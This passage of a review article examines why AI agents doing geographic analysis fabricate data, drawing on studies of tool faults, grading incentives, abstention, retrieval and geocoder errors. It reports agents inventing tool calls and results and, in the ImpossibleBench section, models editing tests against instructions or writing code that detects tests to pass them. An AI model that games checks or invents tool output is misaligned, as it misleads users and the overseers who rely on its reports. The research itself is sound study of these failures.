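The tasks explain much of this. In Sethi and colleagues' test, a model that has received an error has no other way to get the value, so it can only report the failure or make something up. In the longer tasks, the agent can try another file or database and make mistakes with it. Half of all retries after a timeout also succeed, and the agent then continues the task normally. Any ordinary mistakes it makes from there also count as fabrications under the judge's scoring. The choice of models probably contributes too, since two of the four agents were Llama models from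 2024.

Geographic work is more like the longer tasks. Suppose the map service times out and the agent finds a ten-year-old school layer elsewhere in the folder. It counts four schools near the hospital, two of which have since closed. If it reports "four schools" without mentioning the timeout or the age of the file, the user gets a wrong answer even though the agent received a clear error. Using the old layer is reasonable as long as the agent tells the user. Address services complicate this further because they can return a valid position for the wrong place.

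Other tests suggest that agents cope better with failed calls than with bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on 12 types of fault, with ten cases of each. On average, they passed about nine in ten cases when a tool failed to run properly, but only about five in ten when it returned poor data. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) altered the tool descriptions, users' requests, tool output and running environment in 15,456 test cases. Across seven models, altered tool output caused the most trouble.

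### How common are silent failures?

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used problem reports from 1,774 public software projects to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. The projects provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Of the failures included in the estimate, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or damaged content without an error, and 9.7% were late or missing replies.

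These are shares of reported problems. Developers can report only what they notice, so silent failures probably make up more than 19.1% of all problems. The paper also warns that public reports over-represent faults that persist and are easy to reproduce.

Iannillo and colleagues then introduced faults in these proportions while agents worked on 25 tasks. The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and software, so a user would usually have received an answer. But the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, kept no greater share of its normal score than gpt-oss-20b. The score measures quality, not honesty, so an agent could also have scored low by giving an incomplete answer and saying what was missing.

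### Answers without a tool call

Tool faults were not the main cause of unsupported answers in Iannillo and colleagues' experiment. Of the 450 runs with faults, 27 produced a plausible answer without evidence from a tool. So did 21 of the 450 runs in which the software that introduced the faults passed every reply through unchanged.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) studied working tools in more detail, testing 19 models on 750 tasks that require a lookup in fields such as finance, medicine and real estate. Each tool returned a value different from the one a model would probably remember, so that answers from memory could be detected.

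The most common failure was not calling the tool at all, which happened in 12% to 29% of tasks depending on the model, averaging about 19%. Most models ignored a returned value in fewer than 6% of tasks, although Llama-3.1-8B did so in 30%. Models rarely added invented details to a real result (2.4% or less for every model). Once they had a usable result, they mostly reported it faithfully. In a mapping task, the greater risk would be that a model gives the hospital's coordinates from memory instead of calling an available geocoder.

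Two further models made no valid tool calls in the tasks that required one, so Soni left them out of the ranking. Some of their answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. The clearer example is glm-4-9b, because mistral-7b may have tried to make calls that the test software failed to recognise.

### An agent with its tools disconnected

In *AgentAM*, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) removed all the tools from their agent, which helps engineers choose settings for a machine that prints metal parts with a laser. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and gets its predictions from tools, such as how much molten metal will spatter at a given laser power. The researchers tested it on 145 prompts, five times each. With the tools connected, every spatter value they checked matched the tools' output.

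They then ran the same prompts with an empty list of tools. None of the 725 runs contained a statement that the model couldn't reach its tools, and 80.4% contained an invented tool call.

Most of these responses would not have convinced a user. In 62.9% of runs, the model wrote the call as text and stopped, so the user would have seen a fragment of code and no answer. In 17.5%, it also invented the tool's result and reported the values as real, in one case with a confidence interval and a measure of the prediction model's accuracy. The 17.5% figure is the better estimate of how often a user would have received fabricated predictions. In another 8.3%, the model invented no call but stated false facts about the prediction model, such as the range of settings it covered.

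The instruction to use "the provided tools for every quantitative answer" probably encouraged the invented calls, since the model had no tools. With a neutral prompt that gave only the model's role, the invented calls disappeared, but the model still supplied values in about 90% of the 505 runs in which it was asked for predictions or settings. It hedged the values in 71% of the runs, gave them as plain estimates in 15% and presented them as the output of a model or database in 5%. It never said that no prediction model was available, but the neutral prompt hadn't mentioned one either. Most of these replies are therefore better described as estimates from general knowledge than as false reports about a tool.

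The agent also made a smaller error when the tools were working. If an engineer asked for a laser power outside the permitted range, the tool used the nearest permitted value and reported that value, but not the range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the agent stated an incorrect range. One answer gave 160–240 watts when the tool accepted 160–430. The agent had seen one limit and made up the other, and the error disappeared once the tool returned both. A map service that shortens a search radius without stating its maximum could lead to the same mistake.

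## Why do models fabricate instead of admitting that something is missing?

Models can admit that something is missing. When a tool returned an explicit error and no other source was available, the main model that Sethi and colleagues tested almost always reported the failure honestly. An explanation of fabrication therefore has to account for honest replies too. Researchers disagree about whether fabrication comes from the model's knowledge, from what its training rewarded, or from how it handles its own uncertainty. Most of their evidence comes from trivia questions, citations and general programming, so applying it to maps is an inference.

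### Facts that the training text rarely states

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model that hasn't read the date can only guess.

Their main result on such facts concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Let *N* be the number of training examples, each a question with a response, and *S* the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once. The singleton rate is *sr* = *S*/*N*. For facts that follow no pattern, the base model's error rate satisfies, with at least 99% probability:

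err ≥ *sr* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model assigns and how often such text occurs. Ordinary pretraining should keep δ small. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, apart from the corrections.

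The link between facts seen once and errors comes from an estimate devised by Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. The singleton rate therefore estimates the share of facts that the model never saw, and the predicted errors can fall on those facts instead of the ones it saw once.

The third term equals 0.90 with 10,000 training examples, which makes the formula almost uninformative. It falls to 0.12 with a million examples and to 0.015 with 100 million.

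The coordinates of small places fit this theory well, because a primary school's name doesn't determine its latitude and many wrong answers are possible. Suppose the training text states a school's position a million times, and 300,000 of those statements are about schools that appear only once. A well-calibrated base model would then be wrong at least 18% of the time (0.30 − 0.12). That assumes people ask about each school in proportion to how often the training text mentions it. Someone who needs a map of a small town asks mostly about obscure places, so the error rate would probably be higher.

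Dataset identifiers fit the formula less well because they partly follow a pattern, and the formula applies only to the arbitrary part of a name. A model that knows `LANDSAT/LC08/C02/T1_L2` can correctly guess that the Landsat 9 version is `LANDSAT/LC09/C02/T1_L2`. Extending a pattern this way can also produce names that don't exist. The formula isn't needed for a file path in a town hall's folder, because the training text never contained that path.

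The argument goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) examines that paper's assumptions. One of the 2023 paper's bounds no longer rules anything out once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen facts, and avoiding this requires a further assumption about how probable individual facts are.

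Facts about a small school are rare, which explains why a guess about one is likely to be wrong, but not why the model guesses, since rarity doesn't force a finished assistant to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor model of ordinary text.

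### When a guess costs nothing

Kalai and colleagues' answer to that second question is that most tests reward guessing. Suppose an agent has no school layer and is considering whether to answer "three schools". Let *p* be the probability that this is right. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and "I don't know" scores 0. The expected score for guessing is:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

If a wrong answer costs nothing, this equals *p*, so any guess with a chance above zero beats an honest admission. To make guessing pay only above some confidence *t*, the test can set the cost at *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score then becomes:

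*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. If the agent has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so it should admit that it doesn't know. Under ordinary grading, the same guess is worth +0.2. (The paper gives the cost for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

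A guessed count could plausibly have a 20% chance of being right, because few hospitals have more than a handful of schools nearby. A guess at a school's exact coordinates is far less likely to be right, but under ordinary grading it still has a higher expected score than no answer.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Many geographic tests do the same. On AutoGEEval, a script that stops and reports that a dataset name is unknown fails just like one that invents a name. *GeoBenchX*, however, gives credit for rejecting an impossible task.

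Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to fabricate. If the search finds no school layer, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting the layer is missing.

### Objections to the grading explanation

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that each wrong answer would lose them points, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and the models still answered almost every question. If models guess because wrong answers carry no penalty, these warnings should have made them guess less. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, yet GPT-5-mini kept answering very hard exam questions while reporting an average confidence of 67%. Instructing the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

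When the researchers applied the scoring rule themselves, using the confidence each model had reported, all ten models scored higher on those questions. But every score stayed below zero, so a model that always abstained would have done better. The models' poor decisions were therefore only part of the problem, because the confidences they reported were also too high.

The result rules out a simple version of the grading theory, in which models work out the best strategy from the rules they are given. It doesn't rule out the version that Kalai and colleagues' argument depends on, in which years of selection and training have made answering a habit. If that version is right, models will change their behaviour if training itself penalises wrong answers.

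An earlier attempt to train a model this way, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed. The model behaved much the same whatever confidence target its prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples a group of responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the responses abstain and half are wrong, the wrong ones score −1 under a mild penalty and −9 under a severe one. In both cases, the calculation gives +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model gets the same training signal from such groups whatever the size of the penalty.

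He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties wouldn't dominate training. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. This is good evidence that penalties can teach a model to abstain, but it doesn't show that a lack of penalties made today's models guess.

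Penalties that depend on a model's reported confidence can also fail. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that a reward for both accuracy and calibration may encourage deliberate wrong answers. A model that outputs "three schools, confidence 0%" is perfectly calibrated if the number was chosen to be wrong. The rule with *t*/(1 − *t*) avoids this problem because it scores only the answer.

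Learning more may not stop models from fabricating. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, among several leading models, the more accurate ones weren't reliably better at judging when they might be wrong. A small model trained to make that judgment did well at it.

### Incentive or inability?

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tries to distinguish a model that can't recall a source from one that has learned to produce something that looks like a source. The study uses 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research, of which a third have well-known sources, a third have real but obscure ones, and a third have none. If models fabricate only because they can't recall a source, they should behave similarly in the last two groups. If incentives matter, their behavior should differ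 between those groups, because an honest answer to a question with an obscure source can still include a real citation.

Assistant training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the rise wasn't concentrated in the cases where Naboulsi had predicted fabrication would be most tempting. The test had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size in its larger sample of 15 models, so this is moderately strong evidence against the prediction.

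Another part of the study changed only the prompt given to each model. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models with assistant training, but not in base models as a group. The effect differed between the two groups by about 42 percentage points across the 15 models. This fits the incentive theory, but assistants may simply have learned to follow instructions, and so write citations when asked. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

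The rare-facts theory alone does not easily explain the 4.8% figure. Base models presumably contain no more information about obscure papers than the assistants built from them, yet they fabricated far less, perhaps because they seldom offered a citation. A request for a map similarly pushes an assistant to produce an answer, because leaving out coordinates that the user wanted in a fixed format would leave an obvious gap.

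### Training on code that runs

Jamie Twiss, who ran the missing-column test, conjectured that if developers train models on code that users accept, and users tend to accept whatever runs without an error, then models learn to avoid errors by any means. Replacing a missing column with row numbers would be a natural result.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides evidence that models will give up a correct program to pass a test. It changes the automated tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct function returns 2, but the altered test expects 3. The instructions take priority, so an agent can pass only by cheating. For the school request, the equivalent would be a test that expects five schools when the layers contain four.

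GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, where researchers had changed a single expected value in the tests. On a set where two tests contradicted each other, it cheated 54% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, although they had been told not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, or that counted how often it had been called and changed its answer to match. Cheating was much rarer on short programming puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of those with one altered value.

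On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the software projects, the strict prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a person cut GPT-5's rate further, to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These results support part of Twiss's conjecture, since the agents often put passing the tests ahead of doing what the user had asked. But they don't show which kind of training produced that preference. Cheating on a test also differs from inventing data, because an agent that cheats has everything it needs to write the correct program. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one for any code that runs and the other also for stopping when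 a column is missing.

The closest study to that experiment is *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for using tools successfully. The model was tested before and after this training on 296 requests that needed a tool it didn't have. It invented the tool or its output in 34.8% of cases before training and 41.4% after, a rise that chance could explain. On a second set of requests, where the model had only an irrelevant tool, the rate of inventing or misusing tools rose from 54.7% to 63.6%. So rewards for success may encourage fabrication, but by themselves they had a modest effect here.

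### Noticing a gap and reporting it

The explanations so far leave open whether a fabricating model has any sign that something is missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a sign inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible beginning. They took the highest score among beginnings that lead to an answer and subtracted the highest among those that lead to something like "I don't know". If this margin is positive, the model is about to answer.

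The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. In a pair with one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable one had the lower margin about 81% of the time on average. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the model would answer them anyway. Questions in one of the three sets require several documents, one of which is left out, which is fairly similar to a folder missing its school layer.

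Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a failure of control, in which the model has the information but doesn't act on it. The averages alone don't prove that, because the 27% could be the questions for which the model had no useful signal.

The same study found stronger evidence by identifying a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components, that influences whether it answers or abstains. Components that favour answering tend to act early, and those that favour abstaining act later and often too weakly. A small classifier that used the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin, so some information about what is missing is lost before the model answers. But multiplying the output of the components that favour abstaining by as much as 1,000 left the number of unsupported answers largely unchanged, so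 a weak late signal can't be the whole explanation.

Other studies also find more signs of doubt in models' internal activity than in their replies. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason can distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but often fail to say so. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe that read a model's internal activity had a calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.036 on a sample of 500 answers, while the model's stated confidence had an error of 0.19. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up information that the model never uses.

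Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models often expressed uncertainty while working through an unanswerable question, then gave a definite answer that left the uncertainty out.

When tools fail, models may instead fabricate because they haven't noticed the problem. The "silent ingestion" that Kaynar and colleagues describe suggests that their agents often hadn't noticed the faulty data, and the contrast between declared and undeclared errors in Sethi and colleagues' test suggests the same about their model. But that model became much more honest when it had to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded, so it could evidently recognise many of the undeclared failures when prompted to check.

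Both problems probably occur in mapping work, but in different situations. When a map service caps its list at 100 schools, an agent has little reason to suspect that any are missing. When an agent has just listed a folder that contains no school layer, the evidence is in its input. If it still reports a count, its reasoning may show whether it noticed that the layer was missing.

### Does reasoning help or hurt?

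Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. Their benchmark includes over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, one of which is about geography. When they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from, abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. The reasoning models often made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it.

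Models from one family, released at successive stages of training, help show where abstention declines. For most kinds of unanswerable question, imitating good responses and learning from preferences both improved abstention. A later stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers to problems such as mathematics, made it worse. When a question's context lacked a necessary detail, the decline began earlier, during the imitation stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training material contained too few incomplete problems. A task with a missing map layer resembles these incomplete questions more than the other kinds.

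Yin and colleagues report a larger effect. When they trained their model to write out its reasoning before each tool call, it invented a tool 90.2% of the time when it had none, compared with 41.4% after the same training without reasoning. They conclude that reasoning itself is most closely associated with the increase. However, the reasoning version also learned the training task much better, scoring 0.45 against 0.28, so it may simply have learned a stronger habit of calling tools.

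Their comparison of finished models shows a milder effect. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised its rate of invented tools from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had no tools, a difference of about four responses. When it had an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is too large an increase to dismiss.

Kaynar and colleagues found the opposite. Their agents fabricated more when they stopped writing out their reasoning. This may be partly because the models' training was left unchanged, and the largest harms come from training. But that doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen3 got worse when only its mode changed, and giving one of Kirichenko and colleagues' models more time to reason either didn't improve its abstention or made it worse.

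How much reasoning helps probably also depends on the task. Kaynar and colleagues' agents had tool results to examine. A model with no tool and no data has nothing to examine, so further reasoning mostly helps it make up an answer. If so, reasoning should help an agent that has received half a list of schools more than one that has received none.

Reasoning training does not always make models less honest. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes GPT-5 as hallucinating significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. The two studies that report harm mostly tested models from 2025 or before, whose training rewarded correct answers to solvable problems, so their results may be another effect of grading rather than of reasoning itself.

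### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they recommend different remedies, and the geographic evidence for most of them is thin.

| Explanation | Remedy it predicts | Closest geographic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The training text rarely or never stated the fact | Supply it from a catalogue, file or geocoder | Extra training on dataset descriptions greatly improved GeoCode-GPT's recall, but improved its code much less |
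| Guessing scores better than admitting a gap | Penalise wrong answers during training | *GeoBenchX* gives credit for rejecting tasks, but only as a test |
| Training rewarded code that runs | Also reward code that stops and reports a problem | None |
| The model doesn't notice the gap | Check the data and declare failures clearly | Agents that see error messages can repair some scripts |
| The model notices but doesn't say so | Require it to report the state of its data | Some models seldom used the rejection tool in *GeoBenchX* |
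| Reasoning training discourages abstention | Include unsolvable problems in that training | Reasoning changed recall of coordinates by four points at most |

None of the evidence in the last column isolates a cause. For the reasoning result, Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues measured whether coordinates were correct, not whether a model admitted that it didn't know them. The study that trained models to prefer real places to invented ones came close to testing the effect of incentives, but its scoring gave no credit for an honest "Cannot Determine".

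Outside geography, Yin and colleagues tried two ways to stop invented tool use in the model they had trained to reason before each tool call. Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate of invented tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest admissions lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its score for ordinary tool use also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. These results favour explanations based on training over a simple misunderstanding of the task, at least for this model.

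Researchers could easily test some of these explanations by removing the school layer and giving the same agent the school request with and without a message that the layer is missing. If the message stops the fabrication, the agent had probably failed to notice the gap. If the agent's reasoning mentions the missing layer but its reply still gives a count, a better error message is unlikely to help, and the next thing to change would be the instructions or the rewards.

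## Which gaps does retrieval close, and which does it leave open?

Retrieval fetches information from an outside source and adds it to the model's input, so that a model that never learned a name or coordinate can copy it instead of fabricating it. The right source depends on what is missing. Function names come from the software's documentation, column names from the data file, and the locations of schools from a map service or a downloaded layer.

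### Looking up function names

In *GEE-OPs*, Hou, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a searchable library of functions for Google Earth Engine. They began with 1,374 records from the official documentation, which give each function's name, purpose, parameters and output type. Such records can settle how to use a function as well as how to spell its name. According to Earth Engine's documentation, for example, the distance passed to `buffer` is in metres unless the caller sets a projection.

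Descriptions don't show how people combine functions, so the researchers also collected 295,943 public scripts. A program removed the comments and converted each script into a syntax tree, which shows how its function calls fit together. Scripts with syntax errors couldn't be converted and were left out. The program used the trees to record which functions follow each other, which contain others and which run independently. It then counted these pairs, identified larger groups of functions that often occur together, and stored each script's full sequence of calls. On 30 scripts that experts annotated by hand, about 93% of the pairs it extracted were correct, and it found about 93% of those present.

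To search the library, another program converts the user's request into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Every record has a vector too. The similarity between a request *q* and a record *d* is:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

This equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program copies the closest records into the prompt, and the model writes its script with them in view. GPT-4o-mini's results on 20 tasks were:

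| Added to the prompt | Scripts that ran | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 45% |
| Function descriptions | 55% | 50% |
| Descriptions and common pairs | 68% | 60% |
| Descriptions, pairs and larger combinations | 75% | 68% |
| All of these and whole sequences | 85% | 71% |

Descriptions alone raised the share of correct results by five percentage points. Most of the gain came from usage examples, so the model seems to have lacked knowledge of which functions belong together more than knowledge of their names.

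Retrieval also changed how the scripts failed. Without it, nearly every script that ran was correct. With the full library, 14% of the scripts ran but gave a wrong result, up from 2%. For the two smaller models in the study, this rate rose from 9% to 13% (LLaMA3-8B) and fell from 11% to 7% (Code Llama-13B), and 20 tasks are too few to establish a pattern. Still, correct names may have stopped some scripts from crashing without fixing their logic, which would explain the increases.

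The library contains no dataset names, because it keeps functions and discards the values that programmers pass to them. *Chain-of-Programming*, by the same group at Wuhan University (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), adds dataset names. Its three knowledge bases cover 14 platforms, 8,729 functions and 2,732 built-in datasets. The model analyses the request, designs a method, writes the code, debugs it and adds comments. A shared store keeps the results of each step for use in later steps. In the first step, the model checks the request for eight items, including the place, the period and the data source, and asks the user for anything essential that is missing.

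On 500 tasks, the whole system raised GPT-4's accuracy from 42.6% to 86.8%. Much of this gain depends on a person, who runs the code up to three times and tells the model whether the result is right. Someone who doesn't know how many schools to expect can't judge the result. In a separate test of the components, retrieval alone raised accuracy from 54.2% to 67.5%, but it added only about four points when the shared store and human feedback were already in use.

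Even these figures are rough. With the store and retrieval but no feedback, GPT-4 scored 75.7% in one experiment. In another, with debugging rounds set to zero, it scored 50.8%. The two settings sound nearly identical, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### When documentation gets in the way

Retrieved documentation can also make code worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Agent for Automatic Geospatial Data Analysis*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the three most relevant items from a collection of manuals, tutorials and solved examples. They scored the functions it called against a reference solution using F1, which penalises both wrong and missing calls. With retrieval, the score rose from 0.659 to 0.716 on a mixture of geospatial libraries but fell from 0.645 to 0.568 on Earth Engine.

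They attribute this to the model already knowing Earth Engine well, which made the extra text mostly noise. They also note that searches work poorly when the request and the documentation share few words. For example, a search based on a request for schools "near" a hospital may miss the page about buffers. Their own agent therefore retrieves documents only when a task names a library.

GEE-OPs, by contrast, reported gains, including for a Llama model of the same size. But one study measured the choice of functions and the other measured whether scripts worked. The GEE-OPs prompts also included usage patterns, which helped more than descriptions did.

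All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models have learned the popular libraries better, so they probably gain less from the same documentation. Documentation should still help with obscure libraries and with functions added after a model's training, as long as it matches the installed version.

More recent systems vary in when they retrieve. The agent that Han and colleagues built can search documentation whenever it is unsure of a function, but confidence in a wrong name would not prompt a search. Han and colleagues also cite GeoColab (2025), which improved on single agents by 7% to 26%. It combines retrieval with three cooperating roles, so the improvement can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

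*GRAIL* (2026) describes a system for RDPro, a library that processes satellite data. The system puts structured documentation, with a short working example for each function, into the prompt during both planning and coding. Its developers also added aliases to the library, so that the names models commonly guess lead to the real functions. If Turf had accepted `unit` as an alias for `units`, the 500-kilometre buffer described earlier would have been 500 metres wide, as intended. Only a library's maintainers can add aliases, and an alias is safe only if the guessed name has one plausible meaning.

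### Training on geographic code instead

Fine-tuning adds the knowledge to the model through further training. GeoCode-GPT, which was trained this way, got better at writing working scripts on its developers' own test but barely improved on later tests. With GEE-OPs, the share of Code Llama-13B's scripts that ran rose from 28% to 71% without further training. The models and tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to prefer fine-tuning for function names.

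Han and colleagues cite a better result for GTChain, a small model trained on artificial chains of GIS tool calls. GTChain scored 32.5% higher than GPT-4 in relative terms, but this was on GTChain's own benchmark, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

A fine-tuned model is also harder to keep up to date. If a catalogue renames a dataset, someone can correct one record in a library, but a fine-tuned model needs more training. *A Dual-Helix Governance Approach Towards Reliable Agentic Artificial Intelligence for WebGIS Development* (2026) criticizes fine-tuning as rigid and instead keeps code patterns and facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked records that the agent can consult in later sessions. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's other knowledge, as it did for the model that learned to reject invented places. It may suit skills that change slowly, such as putting operations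 in the right order, which was a common weakness on the forum benchmark.

### Reading the file before writing the code

For facts about a dataset, the best source is usually the dataset. An agent working on the school request could start with this:

```python
schools = gpd.read_file("schools.shp")
print(schools.columns)
print(schools.crs)
print(schools.total_bounds)
print(schools.head())
```

The output shows the column names, the coordinate system, the extent of the layer and the first few rows. If there is a column called `category`, the agent can list its values. The agent no longer has to guess whether the file is in degrees or covers the right part of the world.

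In Han and colleagues' tests, the inspection they require of their agent eliminated guessed column names. Another eight failures occurred because models changed the capitalization of file names, which Linux treats as different names. Requiring the agent to list the files first eliminated those failures too.

Having a value in context doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In one task, the agent printed data in which a category was spelled "RURAL", but its next script still searched for "Rural". The prompt in that study also included an instruction to print the coordinate system, yet several models used the wrong one in the flood analysis described earlier.

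Even with the file, an agent may not be able to tell what its values mean. Inspecting the file can show that `category` contains the values 1 to 6, but not that 4 means driving schools. That information might be in a separate document or known only to the person who made the file. Once someone supplies it, the agent could store it, for example in a knowledge graph, instead of asking again.

### Finding a layer or querying a map

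When the folder has no school layer, an agent may be able to fetch one. *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (2026) describes LLM-Find (Ning and colleagues, 2025), which writes and runs programs to find, download and prepare data from sources such as OpenStreetMap, elevation models and population statistics. The paper also describes an agent that turns requests into queries to Google's mapping services for air-quality data. A separate module checks and runs the queries.

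A model can also query OpenStreetMap directly. In the language of Overpass, a service that searches the map, the school request might look like this:

```
area["name"="Watertown"]->.town;
nwr["amenity"="hospital"](area.town)->.hospitals;
nwr["amenity"="school"](area.town)(around.hospitals:500);
out count;
```

This query avoids several of the earlier problems. It uses no coordinates from the model's memory, the distance is in metres, and the tag `school` leaves out nurseries, which have a tag of their own. The query can still give a wrong count. There are Watertowns in Massachusetts, New York and Wisconsin, and the first line selects all of them. The query also counts a school twice if volunteers have mapped it as both a point and an outline, and it misses any school that nobody has mapped.

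Little independent evidence shows how well such systems work in practice. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* found proposals for "tool-first grounding", which requires a model to call a GIS function instead of stating a spatial fact from memory. It found no field test of this approach in a working system. Google's results with specialised tools, described earlier, suggest that access to map data can make a large difference. But Google was testing its own product, and the results don't show how often the map data are wrong.

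### Addresses in the wrong place

*Wrong yet Confident* (Padilla, 2026) used 24,501 coordinates from food deliveries made in 2020 in and around Bayamón, Puerto Rico. The deliveries were all successful, so each coordinate marks a place that a driver reached.

The round-trip test sends a coordinate *c* to a geocoding service to get an address, then sends that address back to the same service to get a coordinate *c*′. If both steps work, the distance between *c* and *c*′ should be small. Nobody has to check the addresses by hand, so the method suits large datasets. Padilla applied it to Google, HERE (another commercial service), and Nominatim, which uses OpenStreetMap.

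| Result | Google | HERE | Nominatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates matched to a street address | 54.0% | 80.5% | 76.4% |
| Of those, less than 50 metres off | 50.6% | 91.2% | 95.3% |
| More than 500 metres off | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| More than 2 kilometres off | 10.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Largest error | 56 km | 107 km | 2.3 km |

Google matched 13,221 coordinates to an address, and about 1,322 of the results were more than 2 kilometres off, without reporting an error. In the 30 worst cases, 20 from Google and 10 from HERE, the result was more than 10 kilometres off and still carried the service's label for its most precise matches. An agent would have no reason to doubt such a result. Even a 500-metre error is too large for the school request, because it can move a school from beside the hospital to the edge of the buffer.

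Google both chose and located the addresses in its test, and an error could have arisen in either step, so the 10% is not quite the chance that it will misplace an address a user types in. The test can also miss errors, since a service may choose the wrong street and then locate that street correctly. Each service matched a different set of coordinates, so the percentages don't compare the services on the same places.

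The results also don't show that Nominatim is best everywhere. Padilla attributes its success partly to the volunteers who mapped Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Many of Google's errors arose because it looks for numbered streets, as in the mainland United States, while addresses in Bayamón's housing developments often use lot codes and the name of the development. The study didn't test Google's separate paid address-checking service, which handles these names.

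A reasonable setting can also make a working service return nothing. Developers often add a country code to make a search more accurate, but Nominatim lists Puerto Rico under "US". All 18,719 address searches failed with the code "PR", while 99.8% succeeded with "US". A model could easily write "PR" and then report that the addresses don't exist.

An agent that has trusted coordinates for some places can run the same round trip on them before it relies on a geocoder for other places nearby. If it has only addresses, it can compare the results of two geocoders, though Padilla warns that both can return the same wrong answer.

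### A border that depends on the source

Retrieved data can also contain a political choice that the user never made. In *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, a 2026 opinion article for the Kyiv Independent, the software engineer Ivan Dobrovolsky describes asking Claude for an interactive map of Europe. The map showed Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014, as part of Russia. ChatGPT and Gemini produced the same result.

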